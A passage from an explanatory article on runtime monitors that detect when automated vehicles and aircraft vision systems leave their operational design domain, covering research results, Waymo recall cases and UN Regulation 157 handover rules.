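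Even a perfectly clear line between familiar and unfamiliar images would not separate a network's correct answers from its errors, because networks get some unfamiliar images right and some familiar ones wrong. To measure how much this matters, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, using their knowledge of which dataset each image came from. They tested it in 54 scenarios, which combined two types of network with 27 sets of unfamiliar images. The sets contained either images of objects the network had no category for or images of familiar objects that the researchers had blurred, brightened, pixelated or altered to deceive the network.

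The perfect detector did best in scenarios with unknown objects, which the network always misclassifies. In most of these scenarios, it still missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors occurred on familiar images. In scenarios without unknown objects, it missed more errors and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

These results probably flatter the detector. Suppose a network makes mistakes on 60 of 1,000 familiar images and on all of 1,000 images of unknown objects. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs catches 1,000 of the 1,060 errors, or 94%. If a car meets only ten unknown objects for every 1,000 familiar images, the same detector catches ten of 70 errors, or 14%. (The figures are invented.)

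Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on whether they scored them on detecting unfamiliar inputs or on detecting the model's errors. A developer who chose a monitor by its published score for unfamiliar inputs might choose the wrong one. They used small photographs of single objects, but a newer study found a similar gap in larger, more crowded images.

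*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor trained to predict when an object detector will miss a person. The monitor compares the detector's internal values with a description of the same image from DINO, a general-purpose image model, and rejects the image if the two differ too much. On a set of everyday photographs, the detector found 64.3% of the people. When the monitor was set to reject 5% of the photographs in which the detector had missed nobody, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the photographs that the monitor accepted. Three methods that look for unfamiliar inputs raised the figure only to between 65.1% and 65.5%.

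Part of the difference must come from the training, since Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor learned from labelled failures and the other three methods did not. The tests used no driving footage, and the monitor's advantage was smaller in photographs of rain, snow and fog (71.4% against about 68%). Two of the other three methods did better on line drawings.

Unfamiliar inputs are still worth detecting, because the developer has no evidence that the network can handle an image unlike anything in the training and test data. Rejecting such an image is a precaution, even though the network might have been right. This makes sense for the lorry on its side but does not help the motorcyclist.

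### One monitor of each kind

Dario and colleagues built a monitor for each boundary. An image has to pass all three before the system uses the network's output.

The ODD monitor is a rule check that does not analyze the image. It receives the aircraft's position and attitude from other instruments and compares six values with permitted ranges. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and must not roll more than 10° to either side. If any value is out of range, the monitor rejects the image before the network processes it.

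A rule check for a car can take more calculation. Yu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *SOTIF risk mitigation based on unified ODD monitoring for autonomous vehicles*, derive a speed limit from the intensity of the rain, which affects the car in two ways. A film of water makes the road more slippery, and the LiDAR detects objects only at a shorter distance. The monitor finds the highest speed at which the car can stop within that distance:

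v²/(2μg) + vρ = D

The first term is the braking distance from the earlier example, *ρ* is the response time and *D* is the LiDAR's range in that rain. (The full formula also allows for acceleration during the response time.) With *μ* = 0.45, a response time of half a second and a range of 100 metres, the limit is about 99 km/h. If heavier rain cut the range to 60 metres and left the friction unchanged, the limit would be about 75 km/h. The monitor then applies either this limit or the speed at which the tyres would start to float on the water, whichever is lower. Yu and colleagues tested the approach only in simulated applications.

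The monitor for the training distribution checks general properties of each image, using a method that Torens and colleagues developed for aircraft:

1. For every training image, the engineers calculate its brightness, the saturation of its colours, its entropy (how varied its pixel values are) and the amount of edges in it.
2. They fit a statistical distribution to each of these four properties.
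3. They set limits that cut off the most extreme values, for example the outermost 1%.
4. During operation, the monitor calculates the same properties for each new image and rejects it if any of them is outside its limits.

Fog, for instance, washes out edges and colours. But an overturned lorry may leave all four properties within their limits, so detecting it requires a method that can interpret what the image shows.

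The monitor for the model scope is a box-abstraction monitor, which checks numbers inside the network:

1. The engineers run the trained network on its training images. For each runway it detects, they record the logits, the raw scores in the last layer before the output.
2. They keep only the logits from correct detections.
3. They group similar sets of logits into clusters, and for each cluster they store the lowest and highest value of every logit. With two logits, these limits form a rectangle; with more, they form a box in as many dimensions.
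4. During operation, the monitor accepts a detection only if its logits fall inside one of the boxes.

Suppose a box runs from 2 to 5 for one logit and from 0 to 1 for another. The monitor accepts a detection with values 3 and 0.4 and rejects one with values 3 and 2.5. If the engineers had kept a single wrong detection with values 9 and 4, the box would have stretched to include it, and the monitor would accept both.

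Guérin and colleagues tested the effect of leaving out misclassified training images. One of their networks misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but these tended to lie far from the rest. Removing misclassified images raised the share of errors that a simple box monitor caught across the 54 scenarios from 75% to 77%, and barely changed how often its alarms were right.

A monitor that checks the logits of each detection cannot flag a pedestrian the network fails to detect, because without a detection there are no logits to check. This problem matters more for cars than for landing aircraft. A car's monitor has to examine the layers that process the whole scene.

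### How the three monitors performed on runways

Dario and colleagues trained their network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, validated it on 1,458 more, and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. The network made an error on 20.2% of the test images. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, marked one in the wrong place or outlined it too loosely, and their standard for the outline was stricter than usual.

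They measured each monitor with three figures, each a share of all the images in the test set. Safety gain is the share that the network got wrong and the monitor rejected. Residual hazard is the share that the network got wrong but the monitor accepted. Availability cost is the share that the network got right but the monitor rejected.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
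|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Rule check (ODD) | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| Image properties (training distribution) | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| Boxes (model scope) | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| Rule check and image properties | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 |
| Rule check and boxes | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 |
| Image properties and boxes | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

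Together, the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but they unnecessarily rejected 31% of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that the system would be unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

The figures look worse when compared with a monitor that rejects images at random. The network is wrong on about 20% of all images, so it would also be wrong on about 20% of those rejected at random. The share was 22% for the rule check and 21% for the image properties, so neither was much better than chance. Only the box monitor did much better, at 38%. With all three in place, the network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted, compared with 20.2% without any monitor, so most of the drop in residual hazard came from using the network less.

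The rule check was meant to reject images from outside the permitted approach, whether or not the network could handle them, so this does not mean that it malfunctioned.

Dario and colleagues call the three monitors complementary because their combined safety gain nearly matches the sum of their individual gains. The individual gains add up to 0.127, and the combined gain is 0.097. If the monitors caught errors independently of one another, the combined gain would be about 0.102. The result is a good reason to use several monitors, but weak evidence that each one catches a different type of error.

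The researchers also tested the monitors on images with added noise, fog, blur or extra brightness, which made the differences between them clearer. The rule check could not detect these changes because the aircraft's position stayed the same. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. The image-property monitor rejected every image, while the box monitor caught errors on only 4.7%, probably because the noise also disturbs the internal values it depends on.

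The image-property monitor did worse with subtler changes. In moderate fog, it rejected 79% of the images, although the network was right on three quarters of those. With moderate frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images, but the monitor caught errors on only 6%.

The percentages do not apply to cars. Each landing image contains exactly one runway, while a street may contain dozens of road users, some hidden. The rule check also relied on aircraft instruments, and cars have no equivalent instruments for many of their ODD conditions. The test treated every image separately, but a car receives many images each second. Its monitor could raise an alarm only after several suspicious images in a row, which would reduce false alarms but delay real ones.

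The evaluation method does apply to cars. Developers can measure all their monitors with the same three figures and check how much of their training data lies inside the ODD.

### Results from driving data

Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor is an advanced example of such methods applied to real driving data. It takes values from two early layers of the LiDAR network, which process the whole scene, and summarises each channel with five statistics, including the average and the maximum. A small network then uses the summaries from four successive frames, covering 1.5 seconds, to estimate the probability that the LiDAR network is currently missing a road user.

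When one frame with an error and one without are picked at random, the monitor assigns the first a higher probability of error 70.4% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and the same monitor scored 68.6% when its input was limited to a single frame. The LiDAR network's own confidence did worse than guessing, at 43.6%, perhaps because the network misses more objects in crowded scenes, where it also detects some objects with high confidence.

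This signal is real but weak. When the monitor is set to catch 95% of the frames with errors, it also raises false alarms on 75.9% of the frames without errors. In 1,000 frames, it would catch about 145 of the 153 with errors and raise 643 false alarms. If it were set to catch only half of the frames with errors, it would still raise about 203 false alarms. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as a lightweight supervisory signal and do not claim that it could ensure safety by itself.

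The test counts a frame as an error even if the missed road user is a parked car that the vehicle would have passed safely. A collision usually takes a lasting error involving an object in the vehicle's path, so the model scope is narrower than the range of conditions in which the whole car stays safe.

Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, estimate how reliable a network is in the current conditions rather than judging individual errors. They took 4,110 images of German speed signs and added five levels of haze and five of blur, in all 25 combinations. A sign classifier's accuracy was at least 70% in 15 combinations, between 40% and 70% in seven, and below 40% in three. They matched these three bands to normal driving, a lower top speed, and a handover or stop, respectively. They then trained a second network to recognise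 the band from a single image, which it did correctly 92% of the time.

The thresholds are only illustrations, since few people would accept a car that misreads 30% of speed signs. The 92% may be too high, because the researchers split the images at random, which probably put versions of the same photograph in both the training and test data. But the approach gives a learned monitor an output that the vehicle can act on.

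Other researchers use learned models to recognise the conditions on the declared list. A vision-language model, which answers written questions about an image, can look for a new condition without retraining. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested this with 232 conditions, such as types of road marking, surface damage and intensities of rain. They collected ten images of each and measured recall, the share of images in which a model named the right condition.

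GPT-4o's recall depended heavily on the prompt. Recall was 0.40 when the researchers gave the model all 232 conditions as one list. It rose to 0.73 when they split the list among five specialised prompts, such as one for weather and one for signs, and told the model to reason through each image in steps. It fell to 0.22 when they asked the model to identify the type of road before the conditions, because a mistake about the road carried over into the next answer.

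With the best instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.73, GPT-4o 0.72, Llama 4 Maverick 0.67 and Molmo-72B 0.45. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. On another dataset with fewer, more common categories, GPT-4o found 92% of the objects, and 82% of its detections were correct. Ünal and colleagues warn that such results can make the models look readier than they are, because rare conditions are often the ones that matter for safety.

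They conclude that a recall of 0.73 is too low for an on-board sensor, which would miss more than a quarter of the conditions it was supposed to detect. They think the models could be used to check a route before a car drives it, when people can correct the mistakes. Rain is a particular concern. In *Multi-Agent Visual-Language Reasoning for Comprehensive Highway Scene Understanding* (2025), a smaller model recognised every snowy motorway scene and more than 90% of the clear ones, but mistook some rainy scenes for clear weather. If a monitor for the motorway feature made the same mistake, it would fail to detect that the car had left its operational design domain.

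A vision-language model that checks the written list thus has its own model scope and can fail in ordinary conditions, just like the network that steers the car. Engineers can compare several models and treat disagreement as a warning. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) does this with two different perception models and adds a monitor for unfamiliar scenes. Its first evaluation was qualitative and did not test whether the car would switch to its fallback.

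### Combining conditions with the model's record

Dario and colleagues used several monitors, any one of which could reject an image, so false alarms accumulated. Chen Sun's Waterloo dissertation, *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, proposes linking learned components more closely to operating conditions. Engineers first specify the environment and the safety requirements in quantitative terms and determine the ODD from them. They then make the vision networks more robust to natural variation, which can enlarge the ODD. In the process, they also measure how often the networks fail in each known environment. During driving, a Bayesian graphical model, which represents how uncertain facts depend on one another, uses these failure rates to make safety warnings more accurate.

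An invented example shows why this might help. Suppose that tests found that the motorway feature's camera network loses the lane in 8% of images with glare from low sun, but only 0.5% of others. On a wet evening, the car's measurements put the probability of glare at 60%. The risk that the network has lost the lane is then 0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 0.5%, or 5%. A monitor inside the network now raises an alarm, which it does for half of all failures and for 10% of correct outputs. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a failure rises to:

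(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 21%

If the same alarm occurred at noon without glare, the probability of a failure would be only about 2.5%. The car could slow down in the evening and continue normally at noon, even though the network's internal signal was identical. A system in which each monitor could reject an image by itself would respond the same way both times.

This calculation combines the written conditions with the limits of the learned model and makes a weak internal signal more useful. But it is only as accurate as the failure rates from testing. If the engineers never tested the network in glare, or left glare out of the model, the car would underestimate the risk that evening.

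### Internal signals and the safety assessor

A safety assessor may object that these signals mean nothing to a person. Unlike "heavy rain", "logit 17 is above 3.2" does not identify a hazard that would justify stopping a car. Dario and colleagues themselves call rules about neuron values "opaque and uninformative from a system safety perspective".

The objection applies more to the numbers the monitor checks than to the monitor itself. A box monitor only compares values with stored limits, so an assessor can examine its code as easily as that of a rule check. The assessor can also test whether its alarms coincide with errors on labelled recordings, without knowing what any of the values represent. Engineers can also train a monitor to give meaningful output. Zimmermann and colleagues trained theirs to predict missed people, and Vardal and colleagues trained theirs to predict a level of reliability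 that calls for a particular response.

Unlike a rule check, the box monitor cannot identify which condition failed, so its alarm does not show whether slowing down would help or whether the next tunnel will cause another alarm. An assessor also cannot work out from the boxes which roads will give the car trouble. This is a good reason not to let internal signals replace the written list or authorise driving outside it. If they can only add restrictions, a mistake by the box monitor never permits anything the list forbids.

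The assessor's work also goes out of date sooner, because the boxes fit only one network. After every retraining, the developer has to calculate and test new boxes, even if the declared ODD has not changed.

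## Whether a vehicle can detect the boundary in time

A monitor cannot give a useful warning if its measurements arrive too late. How early they can arrive depends mostly on the condition being measured. The motorway feature can look up the motorway's end point before the trip starts, but it may be able to measure the depth of a flooded dip only by driving into it.

### What a vehicle can measure, and how early

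| How the vehicle finds out | Examples | How early |
|---|---|---|
| From a map | Road type, tunnels, the edge of a permitted district | Kilometres ahead, if the map is up to date |
| From a direct sensor | Its own speed, the time, air temperature, rain on the windscreen | Usually only at the vehicle's current position |
| By inference from other measurements | Road grip, visibility | Sometimes ahead, but with considerable uncertainty |
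| Only after the fact | Depth of floodwater, a road layout that changed overnight | On arrival, or later |

Map conditions are the easiest to forecast. A car travelling at 130 km/h has more than two minutes left when it is five kilometres from the end of the motorway. Direct sensors are accurate, but most measure conditions only where the car is. A rain sensor on the windscreen cannot detect a cloudburst 300 metres ahead.

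Road grip is harder to detect because a car can measure it only by using it. If a car brakes at *a* metres per second squared without sliding, the coefficient of friction is at least *a*/*g*. Gentle braking at 2 m/s² therefore shows only that the coefficient is at least 0.2, which is true of both the dry road (0.8) and the wet one (0.4) from the earlier braking example. To tell them apart, the car would have to brake at more than 3.9 m/s², which is too hard for a routine test in traffic. Even then, it would have measured the grip of the road it had just crossed, but not of the bridge ahead.

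Water depth is even harder to detect. Glen Chou, a researcher at Georgia Tech, told WSB-TV in *Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue* (2026) that driverless cars typically struggle to estimate it precisely. Cameras and lasers mainly measure the surface, which can look the same over five centimetres of water as over fifty. A map with exact road heights could help, because if the edge of still water is 40 centimetres higher than the lowest point of the dip, the water at that point is about 40 centimetres deep. But this calculation fails if the flood has washed away the road surface, a danger that AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) mentions.

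### When the weather also degrades the sensor

Heavy rain can put a car outside its ODD and scatter the laser light the car uses to measure its surroundings. Few reflections from the road ahead could then mean either that the road is empty or that rain is hiding what is on it. A monitor that treats missing reflections as a clear road would make its worst mistakes in the weather it is supposed to detect.

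The car can sometimes use a loss of sensor range as evidence of poor visibility. For example, if its laser normally detects a mapped sign gantry at 150 metres but today detects it only at 80, visibility has probably dropped. On a road without such landmarks, the car needs another source of information.

A second sensor helps most if it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose that one heavy shower in ten is a cloudburst, and that two sensors each miss half of all cloudbursts but detect every other heavy shower. Each sensor misses 5% of heavy showers. Because all the misses occur in cloudbursts, both sensors miss 2.5% of heavy showers (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5), ten times the 0.25% an engineer would expect by assuming that their errors were independent. A simple rain sensor on the windscreen may add more than a second camera, because it does not have to detect anything at a distance.

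Weather services can report rain that the car has not reached yet, and their instruments keep working when the car's sensors fail. However, their data covers areas much larger than a flooded underpass and may arrive late.

In *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring*, Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues propose combining detections from nearby cars and roadside sensors into a shared picture of the traffic. If three cars and a roadside unit all cover the same junction and only one of the cars fails to report a cyclist there, that car has probably missed the cyclist, and the monitor can hand control to a fallback.

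Where to run this monitor is an open problem. A roadside computer is independent of the car but receives only what the car transmits, and it may respond too slowly. A monitor inside the car has access to more data but must process many messages without disturbing the driving software. Cars in the same storm can also lose sensor range together, so their agreement doesn't prove that the road is clear.

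Castelino and colleagues describe a concept and a plan to test it in simulation, so they report no error rates. In Ünal and colleagues' test, the best vision-language model failed to recognise more than a quarter of the conditions, even without time pressure.

### How much road a handover takes

At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres during the ten-second handover from the earlier example. If the driver does not respond, the car still has to stop by itself, which adds to that distance. The table uses a gentle braking rate of 3 m/s².

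| | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-second handover | 167 m | 361 m |
| Gentle stop | 46 m | 217 m |
| Handover without a response, then a gentle stop | 213 m | 578 m |

A sensor with a range of 100 metres gives six seconds' notice at 60 km/h and less than three at 130 km/h, both too short for a ten-second handover. The monitor therefore has to predict when the vehicle will leave its domain, using a map, outside data or changes in conditions. A Level 4 car that can stop without a human needs much less notice, but a gentle stop from 130 km/h still takes more than 200 metres, twice the sensor's range.

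Ten seconds is more than most drivers need to take over, but some need longer. In Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), 26 people in a driving simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds to regain control at 70 mph when nothing urgent was happening. Reading made them slower and less predictable. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies found an average takeover time of roughly 2.7 seconds. Drivers reacted faster in urgent situations and more slowly when holding a phone or tablet.

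The two results are compatible, because drivers in many of the meta-analysis's studies faced an imminent hazard. The slow responses matter more to a developer than the average, since a monitor that allows for the average driver leaves many others too little time. Both figures also measure when drivers act, which may be before they understand the traffic around them. And people in an experiment usually expect to take over at some point, unlike a commuter after months of uneventful trips.

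### Forecasting the exit

Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro (2021), in *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems*, treat the coming exit as a probability. They collect the ODD variables at time *t* in a list *G*ₜ, which covers the surroundings, the system's behaviour and the state of the vehicle. The set 𝒢 contains all the values that the ODD permits. Their simplest forecasting model is:

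Gₜ = Fₜ + Vₜ

Fₜ = Fₜ₋₁ + Wₜ

*F*ₜ is the underlying value, which the car cannot observe directly, *V*ₜ is measurement noise, and *W*ₜ is a random change since the previous step. Using all the data *D*ₜ collected so far, the monitor calculates the probability that the vehicle will be outside its ODD *k* steps later:

q = Pr(Gₜ₊ₖ ∉ 𝒢 | Dₜ)

The developer sets a warning threshold and a higher critical threshold. The response depends on *q*:

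1. If *q* is below both thresholds, the car continues as before.
2. If *q* exceeds only the warning threshold, the car tells the driver that it is approaching its limits.
3. If *q* exceeds the critical threshold, the car issues a stronger warning. It also compares how well it and the driver would be expected to drive over the next *k* steps, using sensor data on the driver's alertness.
4. If the driver is expected to do better, the car requests a takeover. Otherwise, for example if the driver seems to be asleep, it switches to an emergency mode and stops.

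The motorway feature's rain limit of 7.6 mm/h shows how the thresholds work. Suppose the monitor estimates the current intensity at 6 mm/h, with a standard error of 0.5. The sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the rain changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.4 in each half-second step. The variance of the forecast after *k* steps is:

0.5² + k × 0.4² + 0.3²

For a ten-second forecast, *k* is 20 and the variance is 3.54, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.9. Under a normal distribution, the probability of exceeding the limit is then about 20%. With thresholds of 10% and 30%, the driver receives the ordinary warning. If the estimate rises to 7 mm/h, the probability is about 37% and the warning becomes critical. (All these figures except the rain limit are invented.)

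With the first estimate and the five-second horizon that Ríos Insua and colleagues give as an example, the probability would be only about 13%. The rain is the same, but the longer forecast is less certain. Looking further ahead gives the driver more time but produces more warnings about exits that never happen.

This simple model also does not account for trends, so its central forecast is always the current value, even if the rain has been getting heavier for a minute. The general form of the method allows engineers to add a trend. Neither version can predict a flooded dip behind a bend from rain measurements alone.

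In the paper's simulation, a car drives along a single lane of cells that may contain rocks or puddles. Its sensors detect a puddle only one cell ahead, too late to involve the driver, who takes one time step to respond when alert and three when distracted. The car therefore learns how often a puddle follows another puddle (40% of the time) or a clean cell (5%), and it raises an alarm when the chance of a puddle reaches 25%. Once it has learned these frequencies, it can warn of a second puddle after detecting the first, but never of the first.

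Every crash in the first 1,000 simulated trips happened while a distracted driver was in control. Crashes and skids fell substantially when the car was set to request fewer takeovers and take back control sooner. These results follow largely from the assumptions that a distracted driver notices rocks only two cells ahead, may drive four cells per step, and acts one step late. The simulation cannot settle how dangerous real handovers are, but it shows why predicting the car's exit correctly and in time may not be enough, since the driver may not be fit to take over.

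Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, forecast the safety of the system itself, which fits the behavioural view of the ODD. One of their rules requires a taxiing aircraft to stay within five metres of the centreline. The metric is its distance from the centreline minus five, so a value of zero or more is a violation. The monitor predicts a range of future values and uses the pessimistic end to decide whether to warn. If the most likely value is −0.5 but the pessimistic one is +0.2, it raises an alarm.

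In simulations of the aircraft and of a lane-keeping car, the most accurate of several forecasting networks was one whose horizon equalled the minimum reaction time. A developer thus has good reason to forecast no further ahead than the response requires. This favours systems that can brake by themselves, because a monitor that has to get a human driver to take over needs a longer and less accurate forecast.

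### A boundary that a map could have supplied

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry turning across its path, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot was a Level 2 feature, so the driver was supposed to watch the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in its 2017 report that Tesla had designed the feature for limited-access roads, such as motorways. But drivers could also switch it on elsewhere, including on this highway, where vehicles could cross at junctions. The NTSB concluded that the risk of misuse remains unless such systems restrict their own use to the conditions they were designed for.

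The road type was a declared condition that a map could have shown long before the crash, but the car did not enforce the limit. The case supports the view of the ODD as a written list, because a monitor that learned from driving outcomes might have accepted this highway. Crossing lorries rarely cause crashes, so most trips on it would have ended safely.

### Floods that outran the warnings

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, described a harder case in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a defect report filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept the car away in San Antonio, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026). Another unoccupied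 Waymo had needed rescue from high water in the same city on 4 April.

The car detected the hazard but responded badly. Waymo then removed more operating conditions from the system's approved scope, so the flood risk may also have been missing from the earlier list of excluded conditions. A monitor that checked the old list perfectly might therefore have raised no alarm, whereas one that tracked the conditions in which the car stays safe would have had to raise one. This supports the behavioural view of what the ODD should contain.

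A list can, however, be updated quickly. Waymo applied the new weather restrictions and map changes to all 3,791 affected vehicles on the day of the accident, while it was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May.

The new restrictions did not prevent a similar incident in Atlanta on 20 May, because the information that should have activated them came too late. Another unoccupied car got stuck in deep water during a sudden downpour. Waymo said the National Weather Service had not yet issued any warning or advisory, CBS News reported in *Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities*. The storm also outpaced Waymo's own operational triggers, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*.

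Rachel Knudsen, a journalist riding in another Waymo that day, told WSB-TV that her car got through one pool of water and then hit a second without slowing as much as she expected. Her account does not show whether the car failed to detect the water or misjudged its depth.

Waymo then paused service in six cities, partly because of forecasts. The same sequence occurred in San Francisco in November. Several robotaxis blocked traffic because they could not get through flooded streets, and Waymo paused service there (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Five days later, it stopped rides across the Bay Area before the next storm arrived (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). A regional forecast gives plenty of warning, but pausing service because of it also keeps cars off many streets that will not flood.

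### Closed lanes and hidden police officers

The roadworks cases are more mixed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes six events in Phoenix in April in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. The cars did not recognise the signs, which points to the limits of the perception system. But the roadworks were planned, so an up-to-date map could have kept the cars away even if they could not recognise the signs.

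On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo attributes this to giving priority to other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone, but the filing does not give the cause for each car. If a car did not recognise the zone, a monitor of its perception model might have helped. If it recognised the zone but gave priority to another hazard, its perception may have been working perfectly, and only a monitor of the whole car's behaviour could have warned of the danger.

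Waymo's remedy covered several of these possibilities. New software improved recognition, changed the priorities and slowed the car if it might be in a construction zone, while operational changes helped identify planned roadworks. All driverless vehicles had the software by 29 June. But TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* lists eight more events in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. The quickest remedy, as after the flood, was to shrink the permitted domain. California then banned Waymo's cars from its freeways, and the company stopped using freeways throughout the United States.

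A crash on 8 May 2026 shows how a car can lose information it already had. A Waymo detected a police officer's signal to stop at a junction and stopped at the line. Something then briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo completed a software update for this problem on 6 November. A monitor could have determined that the officer was still directing traffic from a longer observation trace, but not from the latest camera image alone.

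Waymo's cars had similar trouble with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that were stopped or stopping for a bus and then moved on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. On the behavioural view, these situations are outside the ODD because the car could not be relied on to follow the rules in them. A developer could object that this turns every driving error into an ODD exit, and that because school buses are an ordinary part of city traffic, it is more sensible to correct the software than to stop operating wherever a bus might appear. The objection is fair for a permanent remedy, but the car is still unsafe near a school bus until the correction works.

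Much less public information is available about power cuts. During outages in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis halted in traffic and caused gridlock, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). That account is not enough to determine whether the cars failed to detect something or detected a problem and stopped in response. Either way, a response that is safe for one car can create a hazard when many cars use it at once.

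### Exits that leave no public trace

All these cases became public because something visible happened, such as a car ending up in a creek or blocking a street. When a robotaxi crosses a flooded dip without damage, there may be no report, even if it was outside its ODD and its monitor raised no alarm.

A rough calculation with invented rates shows how much could be missing. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) quotes the company as providing over half a million trips a week. Suppose the monitor misses an exit on one trip in 10,000, and one in 1,000 of those missed exits leads to a visible incident. There would be about 2,600 missed exits a year but only two or three incidents. A monitor that missed just 26 exits a year would have the same number of incidents if one in ten missed exits led to one. The public could not tell the two monitors apart from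 incident reports, even though the first misses a hundred times as many exits.

Recall filings also do not contain the full ODD, so outsiders often have to infer from the remedy whether a condition was permitted. Outsiders cannot count the times a monitor stopped a car unnecessarily, either. Researchers could find many of the silent exits by comparing the cars' recorded positions with archived rainfall data and roadworks schedules, but they would need the operator's logs.

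## What regulators and standards require at the boundary

Operators rarely publish their logs, but a regulator can demand data as a condition of allowing a car on the road. It can also examine the declared ODD before the first trip, though how closely it does so depends on the kind of certification.

### Approval, self-certification and permits

Under type approval, an authority examines a vehicle design before the manufacturer may sell it. The manufacturer submits the declared ODD with its safety documents, and the authority assesses whether the vehicle is safe within that ODD. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, from the law firm Sidley, explains that EU countries use type approval, while manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles. A US manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet the federal standards, so it has nothing to certify about an ODD if no standard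 mentions one. The regulator intervenes later if it finds a defect.

A permit allows a company to operate certain vehicles, usually in a certain place. The authority can make the ODD a condition of the permit and later narrow the ODD, as California did when it banned Waymo's cars from freeways.

A company may need both an approved vehicle and a permit. *Type Approval for ADS* (2026) warns that automated vehicles are subject to rules beyond type approval, and that gaps between the rules could make deployment unworkable. For example, an approval authority may accept that a shuttle can drive in light rain at 40 km/h, but a city may still have to decide which streets the shuttle can use.

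### From a detected limit to a stopped car

UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 automated lane keeping systems for motorways, has the most detailed rules on what happens at the boundary. It came into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record (2020). It originally allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. An amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), which took effect in January 2023, raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions for lane changes.

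The manufacturer defines the ODD within limits set by the regulation. The driver can activate the system only on roads that prohibit pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. After the 2016 Tesla crash in Florida, the NTSB found that Tesla's system lacked this kind of restriction.

The permitted speed also depends on how far ahead the sensors can detect objects. A system designed for 60 km/h needs a range of at least 46 metres, and one designed for 130 km/h needs at least 150 metres. Since bad weather can shorten this range, the system must detect the loss and respond, for instance by slowing down or handing back control. The manufacturer describes how the system does this and the approval authority assesses the description, but the regulation sets no rainfall threshold.

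When the system reaches a limit, the sequence is as follows:

1. The system recognises that it can't continue. The manufacturer has to declare in advance which types of situation require a handover.
2. It issues a transition demand, the regulation's term for a request to take over. If it knows about the limit in advance, as with a motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before that point even if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event, such as bad weather or missing lane markings, it issues the demand on detection.
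3. It keeps driving and may slow down. If the driver has been watching a film on the car's own display, the display switches off, as the copy of the regulation published by MarkLines explains. The warning must intensify within four seconds.
4. If the driver has not taken over, the system starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, but normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began.
5. The car switches on its hazard lights and brakes, generally at no more than 4 m/s², until it stops or the driver takes over.

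There are exceptions for emergencies. The system may start the manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure, and it must brake harder if a collision is imminent.

For the motorway feature, these numbers determine how early a planned handover must begin. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 while braking at 4 m/s². Unless the car slows down during the handover, the system has to issue the demand at least 524 metres before the motorway ends. This is more than three times the required sensor range, so in practice the system needs a map. At 60 km/h, it has to issue the demand about 201 metres before the end.

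Unplanned events are harder to regulate. The system must demand a handover when it detects heavy rain, but the regulation sets no deadline for detection. If detection takes eight seconds and the driver does not respond, a car that keeps its speed travels 650 metres in the rain before it starts to brake. If the system never detects the rain, the manufacturer has broken the rule that the system must recognise every situation requiring a handover, but the authority may not find out until there is a crash.

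### The new UN rules for all automated driving systems

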